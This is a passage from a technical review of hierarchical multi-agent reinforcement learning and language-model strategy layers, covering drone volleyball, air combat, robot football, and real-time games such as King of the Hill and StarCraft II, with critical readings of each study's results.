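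The strategy trains by PSRO with an equilibrium mixture of opponents. A new strategy joins the pool when it wins 90% of its rallies or uses up its training budget, and the pool holds at most five strategies. At time $t$, the team's strategy receives the reward

$$r_t^H = c_1 w_t + c_2 h_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is 1 when the team wins the rally, −1 when it loses and 0 otherwise, while $h_t$ is 1 whenever one of the team's rackets touches the ball and 0 otherwise. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the two parts. The second part gives the strategy some guidance before the rally ends, but it also rewards three touches more than two.

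The strategy acts so rarely that ordinary training would waste most of its data. If it decides about once a second, only one in 50 of the simulator's steps contains a decision. A batch of 32,768 steps then holds about 655 decisions, and a small random sample from it may contain very few, which makes the updates noisy.

Zhang and colleagues therefore copy the decisions into a separate buffer and train the strategy only on those. Each entry records the situation, the orders, the total reward until the next decision and the situation then. To test the buffer, they trained one pool of strategies with it and another without it. The pools then played each other in 500 rallies, repeated for three training runs, with each side drawing its strategy from its own pool's equilibrium mixture. The pool trained with the buffer won 90.5% of the time.

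### Changing the strategy and a skill together

While the skills were frozen, the strategies always returned the ball in three touches. In the third stage, Zhang and colleagues let the skills change too, but did not reuse the original skill rewards because these could be misleading in a match. For example, a ball that seems certain to land may still be within an opponent's reach. The old rewards would also tie each skill to its old purpose. The set skill, for instance, had earned up to 400 points for lifting the ball above three metres, which a quick shot over the net might not earn.

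Instead, the skill receives the same reward as the strategy, minus a penalty for drifting from its original version:

$$r_t^L = r_t^H - c_3\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^L \,\|\, \pi^L_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the current skill $\pi^L$ and the original $\pi^L_{\mathrm{ref}}$ choose actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^L \,\|\, \pi^L_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^L}\left[\log \frac{\pi^L(a \mid o)}{\pi^L_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right].$$

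The penalty is zero if the two are identical. It gives the skill feedback at every step, whereas match rewards are too rare to teach it much about how to fly.

The size of $c_3$ makes a big difference. Suppose the skill draws each rotor's thrust from a normal distribution, and training shifts the average thrust of all four rotors by one standard deviation. The divergence is then $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$ per step, or 200 over two seconds of flight. The resulting penalty is 0.02 points if $c_3$ is 0.0001 and 2 points if $c_3$ is 0.01. When a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a 2-point penalty cancels the gain from turning a loss into a win.

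Zhang and colleagues tested penalty values of 0.0001 and 0.01, as well as no penalty, against the frozen team from the second stage. With 0.0001, some saved versions won more than half their rallies. Without a penalty, the team hardly ever won, and with 0.01 its performance collapsed. They attributed the collapse to the skill copying its old behaviour too rigidly. This can't be the full explanation, because an exact copy of the old team would win about half its rallies against the frozen one.

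Changing every skill at once also reduced the win rate to nearly zero, because each skill had to adapt to others that were changing too. The researchers therefore go through the skills one by one, leaving out serve and receive. For each skill, they do the following:

1. They copy the skill and the strategy, and train the two copies together against the frozen team for 4,000 updates.
2. They save a version every 1,000 updates and measure its win rate.
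3. They add the best version of the skill to the pool if it wins more than 70% of its rallies.

The old version of a skill stays in the pool, so a set skill that now suits two-touch play does not replace the one needed for three touches. The larger pool means the strategy's output heads need more options. Keeping the old heads and filling in the new options with average values sped up learning at first, but training a new strategy from scratch led to a higher final win rate.

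### How well the volleyball team plays

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished team in 500 rallies per pairing and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Team | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage team | Five earlier methods, on average | 82.9% |
| Three-stage team | Hand-written strategy, one of the five | 71% |
| Three-stage team | Two-stage team | 71.5% |
| Two-stage team | Nash-averaged opponent | 31.4% |
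| Three-stage team | Nash-averaged opponent | 47.6% |

The other four earlier methods used self-play without separate skills, and the three-stage team won about 86% of its rallies against them. Some of that advantage probably comes from the detailed skill rewards rather than the strategy layer. The hand-written strategy is a harder test because it also uses trained skills.

The 71.5% result is the most direct evidence for joint training, because both teams went through the same first two stages. The result varied by about eight percentage points between training runs. The three-stage team also had more training, which may explain part of the gain.

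One team can beat another without being better overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers therefore built the Nash-averaged opponent from ten trained teams: one from each of the four self-play methods, three two-stage teams and three three-stage teams. They had all ten play each other and calculated the equilibrium of the table of win rates. The opponent draws a team at random with the equilibrium probabilities. Two teams together had 93% of the probability, and a third team had the rest.

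None of the ten teams should win more than half its rallies against this mixture, because the mixture is an equilibrium among them. A score of 47.6% is therefore close to the best any of them could do. The three-stage team may still be far from a global equilibrium of drone volleyball. A team outside the ten might beat it easily, and the researchers did not train new opponents to find its weaknesses.

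Joint training also produced a new attack, similar to what human players call a dump. The passer sends the ball to the setter, who hits it straight over the net instead of lifting it for the attacker. In one recorded rally, the opponents failed to return the ball. The strategy adapted to the new skill by ordering the would-be attacker to hover. Nobody wrote a reward for this play, and the team had to give up one reward for touching the ball to use it. Neither level could have produced it alone, because the frozen set skill always lifted the ball and the old strategy planned for a third touch.

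The strategy layer needs the exact position and motion of every drone and of the ball, which onboard cameras may not provide. The team has played full matches only in simulation. A real drone performed some of the skills without retraining, while a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the ball. It could serve, and it bounced a ball on its racket 29 times in a row.

### Fighter aircraft with a commander

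Training can also stop after the second stage. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) simulated close-range combat between teams of two types of fighter aircraft. A commander policy chooses among three skills: getting into position behind an opponent, attacking, and escaping.

The skills first go through a curriculum of four levels in one-on-one fights:

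1. The opponent flies to random points.
2. The opponent pursues the learner and shoots.
3. The learner fights a copy of itself.
4. In league play, the learner meets opponents that use any of the skills from level 3.

League play improved the attack skill. For one aircraft type, the level-4 version won 64% of its fights against the level-3 version and lost 15%. For the other type, it won 56% and lost 19%.

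The researchers then froze the skills and trained the commander in three-against-three fights. Its reward consists only of 1 to 5 points for destroying an opponent, with more for an attack from behind, and a 5-point penalty if the aircraft crashes or an opponent destroys it. Each order lasts up to 15 steps.

Although the policy is called a commander, it runs separately for each aircraft and observes only that aircraft, its two nearest opponents and its nearest teammate. Only the critic used in training observes everything. The method is therefore centralized training with decentralized execution, with two levels of decisions for each aircraft. The lack of a central view helps the policy scale. A commander trained with three aircraft per team won 90% of fights of that size, 87% with five per team and 83% with ten. A policy without separate skills won none and lost at least 94%.

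The policy without skills, which had 0% wins, also had to learn from the start against strong opponents, without the curriculum or league play. The researchers did not test these factors separately, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of hierarchy. The commander's opponents also chose their skills at random with fixed probabilities, so they could not adapt.

The 90% figure is more informative about the commander's choices, because its opponents used the same trained skills. The opponents attacked 70% of the time, took up position 20% and escaped 10%. The commander used these skills in similar proportions (76%, 20% and 4%), so its advantage probably came from using each one at the right moment.

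*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler two-dimensional simulator and includes several tests of reward design. When each aircraft also received half of its teammates' rewards during skill training, the team fought worse than with individual rewards. The stronger type of aircraft earned more reward and the weaker type earned less, which suggests that the weaker aircraft were relying on their teammates.

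Designing a reward for escape was also difficult. One version gave an aircraft 0.1 points for every step it spent more than 13 km from its opponents and took away 2 points if an opponent destroyed it. An aircraft could earn up to 30 points in a 300-step fight, so being destroyed hardly mattered. Aircraft trained only with penalties survived longer.

Selmonaj and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding only changes in distance. If $\Phi(s)$ is the distance to the opponent divided by the size of the map, the escape skill receives $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each step. The sum over a whole fight is

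$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

However long the aircraft stays away, it can't earn much more than 1 point in total, while crashing or being shot down costs 5.

### Football robots that each run the strategy

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, also trained a strategy over existing skills, but ran it on real four-legged robots. They mainly studied two attackers against one defender. The robots can walk, dribble and kick, and each skill sends motor targets 50 times a second. Five times a second, the strategy chooses one of these skills and one of eight directions, or tells the robot to stop.

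Each robot on a team runs its own copy of the same strategy policy on its own view of the game. The robots share their positions by radio but receive no orders from a central strategy layer. This lets a human replace one of the robots, and in one game a robot passed to its human teammate, who scored.

The researchers train attackers and defenders in turn by fictitious self-play. While one side learns, it plays opponents drawn equally often from a pool of saved policies. Its score is its share of wins plus half its share of draws. Once the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, the learning side's policy joins its own pool and the other side starts to learn. The attackers learned to pass or run with the ball depending on what the defender did. In one case, an attacker blocked the defender's path so that its teammate could get by and pass the ball forward.

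The strategy gains 1,000 points for scoring a goal and loses 1,000 for conceding one, with smaller rewards for actions such as moving the ball forward. Su and colleagues stress that no reward is for coordination. However, a robot earns points for approaching the ball only if it is the closest on its team, and it loses points for getting too close to other robots. Both rules discourage teammates from chasing the ball at the same time.

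Against a stationary opponent, the team with separate skills won 98.3% of 1,000 games, while a policy that controlled the motors directly won 37.5%. This comparison measures the benefit of having skills, since an opponent that never moves does not test strategy.

The choice of skills mattered too. With only walking, or walking and dribbling, some training runs never found an effective strategy. But a larger set was not always better. The researchers had also trained a skill for stopping an incoming pass, but the strategy stopped using it and they removed it. A robot had to turn towards its teammate to stop the ball and then turn back towards the goal, so dribbling or kicking the moving ball was faster.

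The final attackers won 89.2% of games against a simple ball-chasing defender when all robots started in their usual areas. Their win rate fell to 81.9% when the defender could start in a larger area, and to 68.9% when the attackers could.

### When to freeze the skills

Freezing the skills is safest when small errors are disastrous. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to box one against one. Most combinations of movements in the robot's 29 joints make it fall over, so a strategy that controls the joints directly learns little about boxing. They used about 30 minutes of movement data from professional boxers to train a network that turns short codes into movements, then froze this network and trained a strategy to choose the codes. Their robots fell much less often and won more fights than robots trained to control their joints directly.

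Freezing the network limits the strategy to movements that the network can produce. Yin and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, their self-play method comes close to an equilibrium, but their argument covers only the game restricted to those movements. An opponent with other movements might still win. In volleyball, the two-stage team trained against equilibrium mixtures of strategies that used the frozen skills, but still lost most of its rallies to the three-stage team.

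General skills make this less of a problem. A football robot that can kick in eight directions can use the same skill to pass, shoot or clear the ball, so a new strategy may not need a new skill. In drone volleyball, by contrast, the set skill sends the ball to one part of the court, so the dump was impossible until that skill changed. Joint training is therefore more likely to help when the skills are narrow, or when matches put players in situations they did not face in practice.

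A compromise is to freeze only the most basic movements. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes two-a-side teams built this way. A frozen controller, trained on recordings of human players, produces the body movements. The players also practise drills such as dribbling and shooting. In full matches, a penalty discourages them from departing from what they learned in the drills, but they can still do so when another action works better.

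Some systems train the strategy and the skills together from the start. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this in one-on-one games such as sumo wrestling, robot air hockey and boxing. The strategy chooses one of five or six skill codes every ten steps and receives only the game reward. The skills receive the game reward plus a bonus if another network can recognise the code from the player's movements. Each level has its own critic and its own buffer, so the many low-level steps do not outweigh the few strategic decisions. In sumo, people won two of 20 games against the finished policy.

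This seems to conflict with the volleyball result, where changing all the skills at once led to almost no wins. But in Rho and colleagues' games, a player has no teammates whose skills are changing at the same time. Its skills also share one network, and the bonus for recognisable movements gives them feedback at every step. Rho and colleagues did not compare their method with staged training, so it is unclear whether training both levels together from the start made the players stronger.

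Once a team works with frozen skills, its designers can test joint training on one skill with relatively little extra training. In Zhang and colleagues' system, this takes about 131 million recorded steps, compared with a billion to train the skill originally. If the new version doesn't clearly beat the frozen team, the designers can keep the old skill.

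## Language models as team strategists

The volleyball team's strategy layer needed training through self-play against a pool of opponents. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can fill the same role without self-play. The designers describe the rules, the skills and the current situation in words, and the model outputs an order for each player. The designers change the strategy by editing the description.

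Language models are too slow to control players directly. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured typical delays of 1.5 to 3.2 seconds for three commercial models, while each volleyball drone needs a new motor command every 0.02 seconds. A strategy layer can tolerate some delay because the skills keep running while the model prepares its answer, but the situation has changed by the time the answer arrives. A general-purpose model has also had no practice with the team's skills, so it may order something the team does badly.

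### Two players and four skills

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model as the strategy layer in a two-against-two shooting game called King of the Hill. A team wins by occupying a marked zone for a total of eight seconds. When a player dies, its team loses half its progress and the player returns to the game. If neither team has won after 60 seconds, the game is a draw.

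About twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B gives each player one of four skills:

- Navigate: move towards the zone.
- Combat: attack visible opponents.
- Secure: defend the zone from inside.
- Retreat: fetch a health pickup when badly hurt.

Each skill is a small network trained with PPO for 10 million steps on its own reward. It uses one player's observations to choose an action 12.5 times a second, so a player takes about six actions per order.

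The model receives fixed instructions and an updated description of the game. The instructions cover the rules and when to use each skill. They also include the advice that when one player holds the zone, the other should guard it using Combat, so the researchers wrote part of the strategy by hand. The description uses words for most quantities. For example, health above 66% is "high", and a distance may be "near", "mid" or "far". The model must answer immediately with two numbers and no explanation. The answer "3,2" means that player 1 should use Secure and player 2 should use Combat.

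A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so its choice for player 2 can depend on its choice for player 1. Like any layer that chooses orders in sequence, it can in principle produce any mixture of joint orders. However, Hösch and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0.1, which makes its answers almost deterministic. At temperature $T$, each option's original probability $p$ is replaced by a weight proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If the model originally favours one order over another by 0.6 to 0.4, it now chooses that order with probability

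$$\frac{0.6^{10}}{0.6^{10} + 0.4^{10}} \approx 0.98.$$

An opponent who worked out the model's preferences could predict most of its orders.

The researchers compared this team with two others. One follows a behaviour tree, a hand-written set of rules that the players check in order of priority, starting with whether to retreat. The tree can use the same information as the language model, and it coordinates the players so that only one takes the job of holding the zone. The other team has no separate skills. Each player uses a policy trained on the whole game for 30 million steps and sees only its own observations. Every pair of teams played 1,000 games.

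| Team A | Team B | A wins | B wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | Language model with skills | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |
| Language model with skills | Players without separate skills | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree | Players without separate skills | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |

Hösch and colleagues call the language model and the behaviour tree statistically equivalent because the difference between them has a p-value of 0.103. That p-value means that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, not that the teams are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the tree's lead runs from about −1 to +11 percentage points, so the tree could be clearly better. To show equivalence, the researchers would have needed to choose the largest difference they considered unimportant and rule out anything larger.

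The match also tests more than strategy. The tree chooses among the same four kinds of behaviour, but it uses rule-based controls. Its players hit with 96% of their shots, while the language model's players hit with 32%.

Unlike the players without separate skills, the language model's team has a view of the whole game, four specialised skills and a separate level of decision-making. The experiment changes all of these at once, so any or all of them could explain the team's 67.0% win rate. The tree did even better against the same opponent, so this advantage does not require a language model.

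The players without separate skills lost most of their games, but they killed 2.07 opponents for each death, compared with 0.90 for the language model's team and 0.41 for the tree's. People who played against the team without separate skills noticed that it often stayed away from the zone and shot from a distance. Its training reward gave 3 points for a kill and 10 for winning the game, so four kills were worth more than a win.

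Fifteen people also played against all three teams. The language model's team won 25.6% of its 90 games against people, the behaviour tree's team won 13.3% and the players without skills won 1.1%. However, the language model's team lost slightly more often than it won against the behaviour tree's team.

The predictability of the tree's players may be the reason. Several participants noticed that these players always went for a health pickup at the same health level, while the language model's players switched between skills in more varied ways. The study did not test this explanation. Its 90 games also came from 15 people, so they are not independent and provide weaker evidence than 90 independent games would.

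Hösch and colleagues suggest several reasons why the language model did not beat the tree. It had no information about how well a skill was working, and it sometimes changed orders too early. Changing orders could also put a skill in a situation that had not come up in its training. Policy chaining reduced this problem in drone volleyball, but the King of the Hill skills were trained separately, each in its own practice area.

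### How old an order is

Suppose the language model needs $\delta$ seconds for each answer and starts on the next one immediately. An order based on the situation at time $t$ arrives at $t + \delta$ and stays in force until $t + 2\delta$. The players are therefore following orders based on information between $\delta$ and $2\delta$ seconds old. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, the information is 3.2 to 6.4 seconds old. In King of the Hill, where a team needs to occupy the zone for eight seconds, it could do so for most of that time before its opponents received an order to stop it.

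Wang and colleagues measured the effect of delay in a shooting game with no separate skills. In its cooperative level, four players collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. The game either waits for every answer or advances in steps of 250 or 40 milliseconds. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Player's controller | Typical delay | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
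| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based program | Almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best when the game waited for the models to respond, but it did worse than a smaller, faster model when the game ran at 40 milliseconds per step. The rule-based program beat all the language models when the game did not wait.

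Much of the drop comes from players standing still. Each answer controls a player for only one step, and the player then does nothing until the next answer arrives. At 40 milliseconds per step, Gemini's player acts in about one step out of 81. A team with trained skills would keep moving and shooting between answers. Gemini's score of 0.04 is good evidence against using a slow language model to control players directly, but the same delay would harm a strategy layer less.

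The researchers also tried full central control, with one model in charge of all four players. This increased Gemini's typical delay from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds, because it had more to read and write. Central control improved the score when the game waited for the model's answers, but it helped much less at 250 milliseconds and little or not at all at 40 milliseconds, because the later answers offset the benefit of better coordination. The delays would have been even longer with the models' extended reasoning, which the researchers had turned off.

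A language model can save time by putting more into each response. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) describes a game interface that lets a model move several units at once with a single response. A model can also write a plan that lasts longer, so that the team needs fewer responses, or write the strategy as a program before the match.

### Plans that include waiting

Longer plans create a new problem because players finish their steps at different times. A person understands "Attack when your teammate arrives", but a low-level skill cannot check whether that has happened. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns such instructions into conditions that a program can test. One of its two test games is Honor of Kings, played by two teams of five heroes.

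The language model receives the situation and a task, and then writes an action chain for each player. A chain is a list of steps that the player follows in order. Some steps are actions, such as moving to a place, killing a target or destroying a tower. Others are wait conditions, which come in two types:

- `Wait_agents` holds a player until a teammate has started or finished a particular step.
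- `Wait_entity` holds a player until something in the game meets a condition, such as an enemy's health falling below a certain level.

The model can join two conditions with "and" or "or".

For example, suppose three players have to kill an enemy mage beside a river:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Move to the north bank | Wait until player 2 has finished step 1 | Kill the mage |
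| Player 2 | Move to the south bank | Wait until player 1 has started step 3 | Kill the mage |
| Player 3 | Clear the minor enemies nearby | Wait until the mage's health is below 50% | Kill the mage |

Player 1 reaches the north bank after four seconds and waits until player 2 reaches the south bank at seven seconds. Player 1 then attacks, and player 2 follows at once. Player 3 joins when the mage has lost half its health. If the first two players had attacked on arrival, player 1 would have fought alone for three seconds.

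All this takes only one response from the language model. A simple program tracks each player's current step and checks every game frame whether the player can move on. A waiting player delays only the players whose steps depend on it.

### When everyone waits for somebody else

Wait conditions can also stop the whole team. Suppose the language model tells player 1 to attack after player 2 has started, player 2 to attack after player 3, and player 3 to attack after player 1. Each player waits for another and nobody ever attacks, which computer scientists call a deadlock.

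SyncPlan finds deadlocks using a graph with an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever player $i$ is waiting for player $j$. A deadlock is a cycle in this graph. Before adding an arrow from $i$ to $j$, the program follows the existing arrows from $j$. If they lead to $i$, the new arrow would complete a cycle.

In the example, the graph already contains $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 3$ when player 3 begins to wait for player 1. Starting from player 1, the program follows the arrows to player 2 and then to player 3, so it finds the cycle

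$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 1$$

and requests a new plan. The check is fast because each player usually waits for only one teammate at a time.

A plan can also fail without a deadlock if it becomes stale, meaning that it depends on something that is no longer true. For example, if the mage escapes and recovers its health, player 3 may wait forever even though the graph contains no cycle.

SyncPlan uses a small neural network, the Plan Staleness Detector, to estimate the probability that the current plan needs replacing. Its inputs are the players and objects that matter for the remaining steps, their current state, and how that state has changed over the last three frames. If the probability is above 0.7, the program requests a new plan. In one recorded game, an enemy hero unexpectedly joined a fight and a support player's health dropped. The new plan was for the support player to pull back and heal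 its teammates.

For Honor of Kings, the researchers trained the detector on recorded situations that they had altered, such as by lowering a player's health or moving an enemy closer to the target, and checked that each change invalidated the plan. In validation tests, the chosen version of the detector caught 99% of stale plans, but only 73% of its alarms were correct. Together with its overall accuracy of 87%, these figures imply that it raised an alarm for about a fifth of the plans that were still valid.

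### How much the detector helped

SyncPlan achieved 86.3% of its tasks in Honor of Kings. The researchers also ran the same trained planner without the detector and with new plans at fixed intervals:

| When the team gets a new plan | Tasks achieved | Running time relative to real time |
|---|---|---|
| No staleness detector | 71.4% | 0.72 |
| At fixed intervals, more often | 73.0% | 2.18 |
| At fixed intervals, less often | 77.1% | 1.19 |
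| When the detector raises an alarm | 86.3% | 0.83 |

The detector gave the best results and took little extra time. Replanning at fixed intervals was too slow for real-time play and completed fewer tasks, probably because new plans interrupted players who were still carrying out the old one. Success rates varied by 5 to 9 percentage points between trials, so the exact size of the detector's advantage is uncertain.

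Frequent replanning did far more harm in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare soup. In a kitchen with no unexpected events, SyncPlan completed 96.0% of its tasks. Replanning at fixed intervals lowered its success rate to 17.6% or 29.4%, depending on the interval. The detector made no difference in this kitchen because the plans did not become stale. When the researchers caused accidents, such as a cook dropping an ingredient, the detector raised the success rate from 82.3% to 94.1%.

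The task in Honor of Kings was to kill a named enemy hero, not to win the match. These goals may be quite different, as the King of the Hill players with the best kill ratio showed. The enemy heroes also followed the game's built-in policies, so they could not learn that SyncPlan's players tend to wait for each other before attacking.

The comparison with other planners is also less favourable to SyncPlan than it first appears. You and colleagues report a lead of 17.6 percentage points over the planner DPT-Agent, but they fine-tuned their own planner and used DPT-Agent off the shelf. When all the planners used the same language models without fine-tuning, the differences were smaller:

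| Planner | With Gemini 3.5 Flash | With DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| DPT-Agent | 68.7% | 71.4% |
| SyncPlan | 72.1% | 74.4% |

SyncPlan led DPT-Agent by only about three points, less than its own variation between trials. Most of its final advantage came from training a smaller language model with 7 billion parameters. Imitating plans from recorded matches brought the model to 79.0%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress and success and heavily penalized deadlock, then raised this to 86.3%. A language model can therefore work as a strategy layer without special training, but in this case training made it considerably better.

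In Overcooked, but not in Honor of Kings, the researchers compared SyncPlan with players trained for the task by reinforcement learning alone. SyncPlan beat these players in three of the four settings. In the fourth, a ring-shaped kitchen with accidents, one of the reinforcement learning methods completed 96.2% of its tasks and SyncPlan completed 88.3%.

### Merging advice in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, each side builds an economy and an army. Like AlphaStar, the systems described here treat a whole side as one player, so they don't have to coordinate separate teammates, but they still have the problem of making slow plans for a fast game.

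Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, use several language models in a system called HIMA. They grouped games by human experts according to the types of units in the army, such as mainly air or mainly ground units. They then trained a small specialist model on each of three groups. During a game, HIMA makes a plan as follows:

1. Each specialist proposes what to build over the next three minutes and gives its reasons.
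2. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o-mini, identifies where the proposals agree and conflict.
3. It resolves the conflicts using the specialists' reasons and the current situation. It also considers good ideas that only one specialist proposed.
4. It merges the result into a single plan, with immediate, short-term and long-term actions.

If more than ten enemy units come into view, HIMA drops the plan and starts again. This rule serves a similar purpose to SyncPlan's detector, but it applies whether or not those units affect the plan.

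HIMA won 82% of its games when it played the Protoss race against the built-in Zerg opponent at difficulty level 7. The best earlier language-model system had won 25%. At level 10, HIMA won 16%. It did much worse as either of the game's other two races, Zerg and Terran, winning at most 14% of its games at level 7. Ahn and colleagues suggest that Terran armies need more precise control of individual units than the planner provides.

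The central planner helped little when it received advice from only one model. A single imitation model won 15% of its games at level 7, and 20% with the planner added. Three specialists with the planner won 82%, although together they were smaller than the single model. HIMA also did worse when it combined the specialists' proposals without resolving conflicts between them.

HIMA made only 11 planning calls in an average 20-minute game, each taking about 22.5 seconds, for a total of roughly four minutes. Two earlier systems made 468 and 636 calls, which took 81 and 128 minutes, so they could not have kept up in real time. HIMA won most often when its plans covered three to four minutes. It kept interrupting itself when plans were shorter and reacted too slowly when they were longer.

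### Orders that the game cannot carry out

A planner may order a building that the team lacks the resources to build or a move by a unit that no longer exists. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes StarEvolve, a StarCraft II system that checks for such mistakes. Its planner writes a command such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor turns it into detailed game actions. Verifiers check the command and the actions and return errors for correction.

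Even with these checks, only 48% of StarEvolve's decisions against the level-6 opponent were valid when it used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, compared with 89% when it used the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning the small model on good decisions from games that StarEvolve had won raised its share of valid decisions to 86% and its win rate from 55% to 72%. It also shortened the model's output by about 40%, which should reduce delay.

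A valid order can still be a poor one. In King of the Hill, the language model can always order a player to attack a visible opponent, even if the player aims badly. To evaluate such an order, the model would need data on how often the Combat skill wins a fight from that position. The designers could measure this and add it to the description given to the model, but Hösch and colleagues included only the current situation.

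### A person as the strategist

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the main strategic choices to a human player. The player talks to a language model during a StarCraft II game and might ask for an army of flying units. The model suggests how to build one and, if the player agrees, adjusts a behaviour tree that carries out the strategy. The player can still control units by hand.

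Twelve people each played three games with this help and three without it, all against the level-6 opponent:

| Players | Wins without help | Wins with help | Instruction-following score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four novices | 0% | 42% | 4.1 |
| Four intermediate players | 58% | 75% | 4.4 |
| Four experts | 100% | 100% | 2.8 |

The percentages come from only 12 games each, so the intermediate players' improvement amounts to two extra wins. Ma and colleagues also did not test the behaviour tree without the language model, so novices may have won more often because the tree handled much of the game automatically. The low score for experts suggests that the system had trouble turning more complex instructions into changes to the tree.

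### Tests of newer models

Several of these planners used small or old language models, and newer models might choose better orders. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested recent models as teammates, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 76.6 at its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning. That gain might matter less in a match, where more reasoning usually delays the answer.

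The same paper notes that a model that can complete a task alone is not necessarily a good teammate. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), by contrast, the ranking in two cooperative games was similar to the ranking in solo games, and GPT-5.5 came first in both. However, each team consisted of two copies of the same model, which may predict each other more easily than different models would.

These cooperative tests measure models as team members, so they do not show how well the same models would direct trained skills against an opposing team. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) comes closer, with teams of language models attacking and defending a perimeter. But its simulation pauses while a model prepares an answer, so it does not penalize slow models.

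## Reading the opponent and changing the plan

A team may also need a new plan because its opponents have changed tactics, even if the current plan still seems to be working. The strategy layer can only infer such a change from the opponents' actions, and it must then decide whether switching plans is worth the disruption.

### From a clue to a decision

Suppose a drone team thinks its opponents are equally likely to use a short tactic or a deep one. In the short tactic, the setter hits the second touch straight over the net. In the deep tactic, it lifts the ball for an attack on the back of the court. In earlier rallies, the setter drifted towards the net beforehand 80% of the time with the short tactic and 30% of the time with the deep one. If the strategy layer now sees the setter drift towards the net, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the short tactic as

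$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.73.$$

Whether 0.73 is high enough to act on depends on the stakes. Suppose the team's chances of winning a rally are as follows:

| | Opponents play short | Opponents attack deep |
|---|---|---|
| Stay back (current plan) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Move up | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If $b$ is the probability of the short tactic, moving up gains $0.4b - 0.2(1-b) = 0.6b - 0.2$ on average. If switching were free, it would pay whenever $b$ exceeded 1/3. But drones that are changing position may be out of place when the ball arrives. If this lowers the chance of winning the next rally by 0.2, switching pays in that rally only when

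$$0.6b - 0.2 > 0.2, \quad \text{so} \quad b > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The team should therefore stay back at 0.5 and move up at 0.73. If the new plan will be useful for two rallies, the loss from changing plans counts half as much in each, and the threshold falls to 0.5.

The opponents may also change tactics again before the next rally. If the probability of a change is 0.2, the chance that they will play short is only $0.73 \times 0.8 + 0.27 \times 0.2 \approx 0.64$, and the team should stay back after all. The strategy layer must therefore estimate how often the opponents switch, as well as what they are doing now.

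### Judging plays by their results

The percentages in this example could be estimated from records of the opponent's earlier play. *Exploiting Opponent Modeling For Learning In Multi-agent Adversarial Games* describes models that learn to recognise a defence's play from its players' movements, so that the attacking team can adjust its own play. But a team that meets unknown opponents has no such records.

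The robot football team in *Plays as Effective Multiagent Plans* (Bowling, Browning and Veloso, 2004) avoids the problem by tracking its own results instead of the opponents' behaviour. Its central strategy layer has a camera view of the whole field and a playbook of team plans, called plays. Each play gives the four outfield robots a sequence of tasks and conditions for starting and stopping. The layer picks at random among the plays that fit the situation and follows its choice until the play ends or runs out of time. It then becomes more likely to choose that play again if it succeeded, and less likely if it failed.

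The standard measure of such a method is regret, the extra reward that the team would have earned by always using the play that turned out best:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_i \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t^i - \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t^{x_t}.$$

Here $r_t^i$ is the reward for using play $i$ at time $t$, and $x_t$ is the play the team chose. This approach works without a theory of what the opponents are doing. But the team learns about a play only by trying it, so it may concede goals before it finds a good one.

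### One response for each tactic

A team can save time during the match by preparing responses beforehand. *Near-Optimal Adversarial Policy Switching for Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems* (Hoang, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a game of capture the flag between teams of robots. Each team knows where its own flag is but has to search ten places for the other team's flag. Capturing it earns 500 points, and a team loses 10 points when an opponent catches one of its robots.

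The researchers wrote four tactics for a team of three opponents, ranging from all-out defence to all-out attack. They then built the other team's policy in two steps:

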